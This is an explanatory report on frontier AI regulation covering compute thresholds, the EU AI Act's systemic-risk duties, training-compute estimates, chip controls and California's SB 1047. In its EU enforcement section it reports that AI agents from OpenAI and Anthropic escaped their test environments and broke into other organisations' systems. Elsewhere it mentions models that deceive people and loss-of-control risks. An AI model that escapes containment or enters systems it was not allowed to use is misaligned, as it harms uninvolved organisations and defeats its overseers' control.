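# Regulating Frontier AI Models: Compute Thresholds, Chip Export Controls and the Dispute over When Harms Will Come

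## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, export rules and agreements by which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing power in training. The United States revoked a federal reporting rule that also used a computing threshold, and its federal government now relies mostly on promises from the companies. The United Kingdom tests new models by agreement with their developers. Politics and money explain part of the difference between these approaches, but much of it comes from disagreement over whether computing power is a sensible basis for regulation and how soon severe harms would arrive.

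### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, pointed out that these two kinds of definition cover increasingly different models over time. A dangerous model remains dangerous when a better one appears, so a definition based on danger still covers it after it has fallen too far behind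 the newest models to meet a definition based on relative capability.

Developers make such a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal connections until its outputs improve. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By early 2026 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, and a frontier run cost about $500 million in computation alone. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a set of regularly updated estimates from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that frontier training compute was growing fivefold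 a year, or doubling roughly every five months.

Developers pay for this because more compute has so far produced better models. Under this pattern, known as scaling laws, a tenfold increase in training compute improves performance by a fairly predictable amount on many tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold in size. They also stress that it is empirical and could break down at larger scales, and that a better score does not necessarily mean a more useful product.

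Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability for two reasons. The first is that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of perhaps three each year, with estimates ranging from two to six. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years. The second is inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A model that works through more intermediate steps, or tries a problem many times, often does better with no further training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference compute. None of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey attaches a duty to inference.

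Training compute is therefore a proxy. It works better for identifying, before any testing, the few new models that deserve a closer look than for measuring how dangerous any one of them is. A stringent rule based on it also gives developers a reason to manipulate the count. Toner and Fist compare this to American bank reporting, where many customers split large sums into smaller ones once institutions had to report transactions above $10,000.

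### Why chips attract regulators

Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, because anyone who has a copy of data or an algorithm can make another, while a chip is a physical object whose owner can refuse to let others use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through computing power on this difference. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and look up how fast each one runs. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips draws so much electricity that it is difficult to hide.

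Chips are also expensive, and few firms make them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars, so a cluster of 100,000 costs billions. The American company Nvidia designs most high-end AI chips, and *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reports industry estimates that it has around 80% of the market for data-centre chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect who trains frontier models anywhere. This concentration could fade, though. Huawei and Cambricon already supply the Chinese market, and American export controls have helped them do so.

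Regulators can count chips without knowing what those chips computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Sastry and colleagues also warn about privacy, about giving too much power to whoever controls the chips, and about small specialised models that could be dangerous on very little compute.

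### The menu of rules

The lightest instrument is a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

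The next approach is disclosure. A government might keep a register of frontier models in which developers record the training compute, the results of tests for dangerous abilities and the security measures in place. This approach also includes protection for employees who report problems. Disclosure costs companies little and helps regulators learn about the field, but companies still judge their own work, and some of the most important information, such as how a developer guards a model against theft, should stay confidential.

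In an audit, an outside body examines non-public information, checks whether the developer's claims are true and publishes a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from reviews that rely heavily on what the company provides to reviews that could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. An audit under the White House accord may look the same to the people involved as one under a statute, but the two differ in what happens when a company refuses.

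A licence or a power to block goes further, because the developer needs permission before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the approval of new drugs and the licensing of banks. They considered requiring a licence to release a model widely, and also one to train it, because someone could steal a model before its release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version that encourages participation by making it a condition of access to the newest chips. Only developers who submitted to oversight could train potentially risky systems.

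The strictest instrument is a cap, a level of training compute that nobody may exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals related to international agreements. Four of them include numerical caps, which span a thousandfold range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower caps would forbid training on a scale that companies have already reached.

A light approach relies on voluntary commitments, disclosure, existing law, and rules on how models are used instead of on the models themselves. A stringent approach puts binding duties on developers before harm occurs, backed by penalties or the power to block a model. Audits can be part of either approach.

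How strict a rule is and what it applies to are separate choices. There are four main targets.

| Target | How the rule attaches | In its favour | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Duties apply above a set amount of training compute or a tested level of ability | Spares small developers | Ability that comes from inference or later modification |
| The company | Duties apply to a large developer as a whole | Reaches security, management and models in internal use | A small firm with a capable model |
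| The use | Duties apply to whoever uses AI for hiring, medicine and so on | Resembles most product law | Copies that nobody can trace |
| The chip | The seller or cloud provider needs a licence or must check its customers | Few suppliers, countable goods | Smuggled chips, and training that needs fewer of them |

Rules on uses appeal because the same model may help both a doctor and a fraudster, and only the fraudster does harm. Sastry and colleagues accept that such rules will be part of any regime but think they are inadequate against the worst cases. A copy of a model can run on modest hardware, its user may be a criminal or a hostile state, and some dangers could arise inside the developer's offices before release. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that rules on uses often reach far more businesses than a rule aimed at a few laboratories, even though they sound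 friendlier to markets.

### Three questions under the dispute

*Frontier AI Regulation* set out the early case for binding rules. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that models spread quickly. They expected self-regulation to fall short. They wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities as dangerous as those they feared. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues record, several developers were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. But the argument is still roughly the same, and it is easier to follow as three questions.

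People disagree about how severe the harms could be. Those usually cited are weapons that a non-expert could build with a model's help, large-scale hacking, and AI systems that escape human control. The relevant measure is how much harm a model adds beyond the harm people could already do without it.

People disagree about when the harms would come. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act before the evidence is firm, but they may be too late if they wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

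Even people who agree on everything else disagree about whether rules written now would help. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that premature rules could be wrong and hard to change, burden safety research along with other work, and strengthen the largest companies. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write specific tests into law because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. The argument for starting early is that a regulator with modest powers would have time to hire experts and learn the subject before it needs that expertise.

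A supporter of stringent rules has to argue that the harms would be severe, that they will come fairly soon and that the rules would help. An opponent needs to dispute only one of these claims. This makes the case for stringent rules look weaker than it is, because supporters don't need to be certain of any of the three. A modest chance of a very large harm within a few years can justify a rule that is likely to work and imposes little burden.

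People who agree about how severe a harm would be can disagree about policy just because they expect it at different times. Toner and Fist thought it unwise for governments to dismiss the possibility of AI-enabled biological attacks or of systems that replicate on their own. But they noted that experts disagreed about when, or whether, these would happen, so they recommended starting with a register of models and adding a fuller regime later if the information gathered justified it. Someone who shared their concerns but expected the attacks within a year would find that sequence too slow.

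Or suppose two officials both worry that AI agents in charge of a power grid could black out a country. One has seen coding assistants reach most software developers within a few years and wants binding tests before any grid agent goes on sale. The other expects slower adoption, as in hospitals, where Bengio and colleagues note that accurate diagnostic systems often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. That official would rather use the time to develop good standards.

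Views within each camp vary, and some positions cross the divide. Supporters of binding rules include many AI safety researchers and, at the far end, proponents of an international cap. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Some technical critics object specifically to thresholds. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has argued that they are shortsighted because they ignore what happens at inference. She was also one of the many contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, along with staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim in it. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that one can doubt most AI regulation and still want oversight of the leading laboratories, and it regards compute thresholds as a light-touch way to provide that oversight, at least for a time. Others want strict controls on chips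 but few rules for models. The American government comes close to this position, since it bars the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China while asking domestic developers for voluntary commitments.

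## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but Chapter V puts duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. It identifies the most powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, which alone enforces this chapter, gained the power to fine companies that break it.

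### How a model comes under the rules

Chapter V has two levels. The lower one covers every general-purpose model on the European market, but the Act sets no compute threshold for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Under the guidelines, a model that can do only one job, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose even at ten times that amount.

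The Act calls the company behind such a model its provider. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it.

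The upper level is for models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have them under the European Commission's *Article 51*. It is then up to the provider to argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. A company that plans to use 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking its compute, because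 later training also counts towards the total.

With the notification, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It can send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The Commission will not accept safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as a reason, but they count towards the provider's duty to reduce systemic risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not regard "high-impact" as a fixed level of ability, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A model just above 10²⁵ FLOP that is much less capable than the best models of its time therefore has a reasonable chance of avoiding the systemic-risk classification.

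The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper level, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of that annex, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data and the compute. The European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and the tools a model can operate. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

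### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four further duties for a provider in the upper level. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also secure the model and its hardware against attack. An open-source model in the upper level loses its exemption from documentation.

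The provider notifies the Commission about a model but can release it without waiting for approval. The Commission can intervene afterwards, so the regime is stricter than disclosure alone but looser than the drug-style approval that some early supporters of regulation had in mind.

Terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity are imprecise, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the detail, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the upper level. Companies that sign this chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each model and to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

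Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, which is aimed at catastrophic risks, and called the copyright part an overreach. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed.

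Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the Act. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Some critics find the arrangement too weak. Ansari cites the scholar Carey, who argues that the Act's reliance on "systemic risk" institutionalises uncertainty and lets private companies do much of the work of defining the risks.

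### How to calculate a model's training compute

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

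Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, released that December. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so 37 billion is the number to use in the formula.

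| Model | Parameters used in formula | Tokens | Training compute | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 times the line |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About a third of it |
| DeepSeek-V3, if one wrongly used all parameters | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 times the line |

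The last row shows that using the wrong parameter count would make V3 seem to need more compute than Llama.

The result can be checked with a second method, which is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of peak speed, which is within Meta's reported range, this comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the formula gives. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours. To reach 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, each chip had to average about a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or a sixth of its peak in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the run. Both figures are plausible, so there is no serious doubt that Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold and DeepSeek's model is below it.

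Cases close to the threshold would be harder to judge, because the Commission allows an error of 30% in a provider's estimate. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true total was just over the threshold. The total also depends on what is included. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the generation of artificial data that anyone can download.

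### DeepSeek as a test of the threshold

The Act's presumption of systemic risk covers Llama 3.1 405B but not V3, even though, in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks and came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

DeepSeek then released R1 in January 2025. It built R1 from V3 using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, to teach the model to work through problems at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek later reported that this extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 had needed. The large gain in ability therefore added little to the training compute that the law counts.

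The Act's lower level still covers V3 and R1 if DeepSeek supplies them in Europe, because training each took far more than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission could also designate either model, but DeepSeek published the parameters of both, and by the time officials had assessed them, people all over the world had copies that DeepSeek could not recall.

DeepSeek's model shows that a model can be near the frontier with a third of the compute set by the threshold. DeepSeek used 11.5 times less compute than Meta had used for Llama five months earlier, but that difference does not measure general progress, because Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token when more efficient designs already existed.

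### Why compute tracks danger imperfectly

The most straightforward problem is that the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls over time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of years until developers can reproduce it with 10²⁵ FLOP is the logarithm of ten divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement in training efficiency. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2026 that efficiency improves perhaps threefold each year, which gives about 2.1 years. The ends of their range, twofold and sixfold, give 3.3 and 1.3 years.

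In December 2023, negotiators set the European Union's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen threefold a year since then, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is not far above the level at which the Commission starts to classify a model as general-purpose.

Distillation can also make two models with the same compute total differ greatly in ability. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher, and so passes on some of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. The Commission's guidelines leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total because a company often does not know how much compute went into someone else's teacher. DeepSeek used the technique to make six small models from R1, the largest with 70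 billion parameters, and all of them stayed below the threshold.

More inference compute can make up for less training, but it is difficult to write into a threshold because the amount changes with every customer and task, while the training total is fixed once training ends. Programs around a model can also add ability by giving it tools and memory. According to Ansari, the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways around a threshold. Three build on existing models: fine-tuning them, reusing their parts, and enlarging them. The fourth is heavy use of inference.

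A model's risk depends on its safeguards, its users and the purpose of its training as well as its ability, so even a perfect measure of ability would be a poor measure of risk. Sara Hooker goes further and argues that more compute does not reliably mean more risk. A model that designs proteins could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertising copy.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) support using thresholds but accept much of this. They found that the link between initial training compute and ability had weakened as developers turned to reasoning at inference, synthetic data, and self-play, in which a model learns by practising against itself. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell a new model from a new version of an old one. They wrote that their recommendations would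 probably have been different a year earlier. Of the reasoning-model developers they discussed, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training, so outsiders could not test the link between compute and ability for the others.

### The threshold as a cheap first filter

Supporters answer that critics judge the threshold by a purpose it was never meant to serve. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from autumn 2024, describes a two-stage system in which regulators use compute to choose which models to test, and impose restrictions only if the tests find a problem. This saves them from testing thousands of models that obviously wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

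The argument is strongest when compute is compared with the alternatives. A government that regulated by tested ability alone would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which small companies would find hardest to afford. Compute is known in advance, unlike the number of users, which is known only after release. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly catches companies that can pay for the tests. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check compute, for instance by comparing the formula with the record of chip use, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large data centres. They concluded that other measures do worse on these points.

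The European Union uses its compute threshold largely to select models for testing. Providers must test models above the threshold, and any order to restrict or withdraw a model depends on what the Commission finds. But the duties on security and incident reporting apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, before anyone has found a danger, so a critic can fairly say that the threshold does more than select models for testing.

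*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relied partly on the observation that the best language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. A few months later, DeepSeek's V3 weakened that part of the argument by beating a model trained with more than eleven times as much. Defenders of the threshold can still reasonably reply that V3 and R1 caught up with abilities that American models already had. If R1 had been able to do something dangerous, tests of o1 might well have revealed it first. On this view, the threshold works as an early warning because new dangers tend to appear first in models trained with very large amounts of compute.

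Early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. After a test reveals a dangerous ability, models trained with less compute will acquire it, and a fixed threshold will miss many of them. The opinion piece openly set this later problem aside. The threshold can therefore satisfy someone worried mainly about the first appearance of an ability, but addressing its spread requires other rules as well.

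Proposals to account for inference include adding reinforcement learning or inference compute to the count and covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines already count compute used for reinforcement learning that changes a model's parameters. Rules on inference are less developed. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that none was adequate against a state that operates its own model.

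### How many models exceed the line, and whether to move it

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Secondary reports give figures ranging from 12 to over 30, and the higher figure is consistent with Epoch AI's data. The true number could be higher because developers do not announce every model. The compute estimates for individual models are also uncertain. When a developer has published no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, so these estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts performance.

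Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold that covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The count of 33 already exceeds that, and leading developers now use more than ten times the current threshold to train a single model. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would help only temporarily. Epoch AI separately projected that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make that threshold hard to operate too.

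Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If regulators want to watch only the frontier, they should raise it as the frontier advances, which would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, probably rightly by now. They should lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have caught V3, but also many models that cause little concern. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models of the day, which favours raising the threshold.

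The Commission can change the number without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text that the Commission displays, although a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had changed other parts of the Act. For now, the main relief for outdated models is the provider's right to contest each model's classification separately.

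### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties were binding from the start, but for the first year the Commission could not punish a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

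Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model is an offence in itself. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

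The Commission's power to access models is unusually far-reaching. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the Commission regulation, which took effect on 10 August. Officials or outside experts can ask for the model's parameters, its source code and the machines that run it, with at least as much access as the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to answer.

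The Commission may not be able to make full use of these powers. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began. The unit can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the European Commission announced in June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office has said that it prefers to hold technical discussions with companies first and to use its formal powers when the discussions are not enough.

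During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the two companies. She said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that they covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

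*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

The companies have a serious legal defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the rules on the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that the two incidents fall outside the law because they happened during tests.

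The Commission has its own arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider must manage its risks throughout. The guidelines also count cyberattacks related to a model among the serious incidents that a provider must report. Ansari cites Pistillo, who concludes that the Act covers AI systems that companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a company could answer that it never intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

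Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models were tested. The argument for it is strongest for a model that no European customer has yet been able to use, and much weaker for another test of a model already on sale. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could end up deciding a dispute.

The argument for a broad exemption is that companies need to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and the threat of fines might lead them to test less or to disclose less when a test goes wrong. The argument for a narrow one is that the organisations whose systems the agents entered never agreed to take part in an experiment. If the broad reading prevails, Europe's strictest duties would apply only once a company puts a model on the market, and only other laws, such as those on hacking, would apply to earlier escapes.

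## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, so a state law there can reach much of the industry. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have legally required developers to take care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed broadly similar laws.

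### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and in August it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the amended text, covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market cloud-computing prices. The cost condition mattered because computing gets cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million one year and the price then halved, a model would need more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but the $100 million would change only with inflation.

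The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, in an attempt to count only the risk that a model added.

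Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and the bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. No official had to approve a release, but a court could later decide that the company had been careless. The court would consider how good the safety plan was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' plans.

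From 2026, the bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a training run that cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, plus damages.

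### The arguments over the bill

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Other supporters included Elon Musk and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, as did the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li.

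One worry was the bill's effect on open-weight models. A company that publishes a model's parameters can't stop others from retraining it or removing its safeguards, yet the bill required the original developer to plan for such changes. After open-source developers objected, the legislature limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning a covered model would also have become responsible for the result. Developers could have complied with these rules, but the bill could still have discouraged open release. They would have had to take reasonable care over inexpensive modifications by other people, and for a dangerous enough model that might have meant keeping the parameters private. Supporters could accept this because nobody can recall a published model, while opponents considered the loss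 of research and products built on open models too great.

Business groups made a broader argument about cost. Jennifer Barrera, head of the California Chamber of Commerce, said in a CalChamber statement that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as a global hub. Wiener called the bill light-touch, and its $100 million condition exempted nearly every start-up. But an audit costs roughly the same whether a model cost $100 million or $1 billion to train, so the expense would have weighed most on the smallest covered companies. This is the more serious form of the claim that regulation protects incumbents. Two incumbents, OpenAI and Meta, opposed the bill, which suggests that they saw little advantage in it. Their opposition doesn't disprove the claim, though, because a company may oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more.

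Other critics thought the harms speculative, since no AI model had caused anything like a mass-casualty attack. Wiener replied that governments tend to wait until technology does harm and then regret it. Newsom agreed on this point, writing in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

The argument against waiting could justify almost any rule against almost any imagined danger unless it comes with a plausible account of how the harm would happen and a rule whose burden is modest compared with the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that meets the first condition: nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause great harm. Physics made that prediction secure. In 2024 the science of testing AI models offered much weaker support for predictions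 about biological weapons or loss of control, though that support grew within months. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Ng wanted the state to address specific abuses instead, such as deepfake pornography. Regulating uses in this way suits harms that a user plainly commits, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why it suits other harms badly. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers can't detect or fix the problem, and they may be its victims. They also use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far rules on uses can reach. The bill would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment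 just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

### Testing the governor's reasons

Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. He said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised models because it covered only large and expensive ones. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

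The point about small models has some merit. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left both large and small ones unregulated. The law Newsom signed a year later uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and applies its main duties to even fewer developers.

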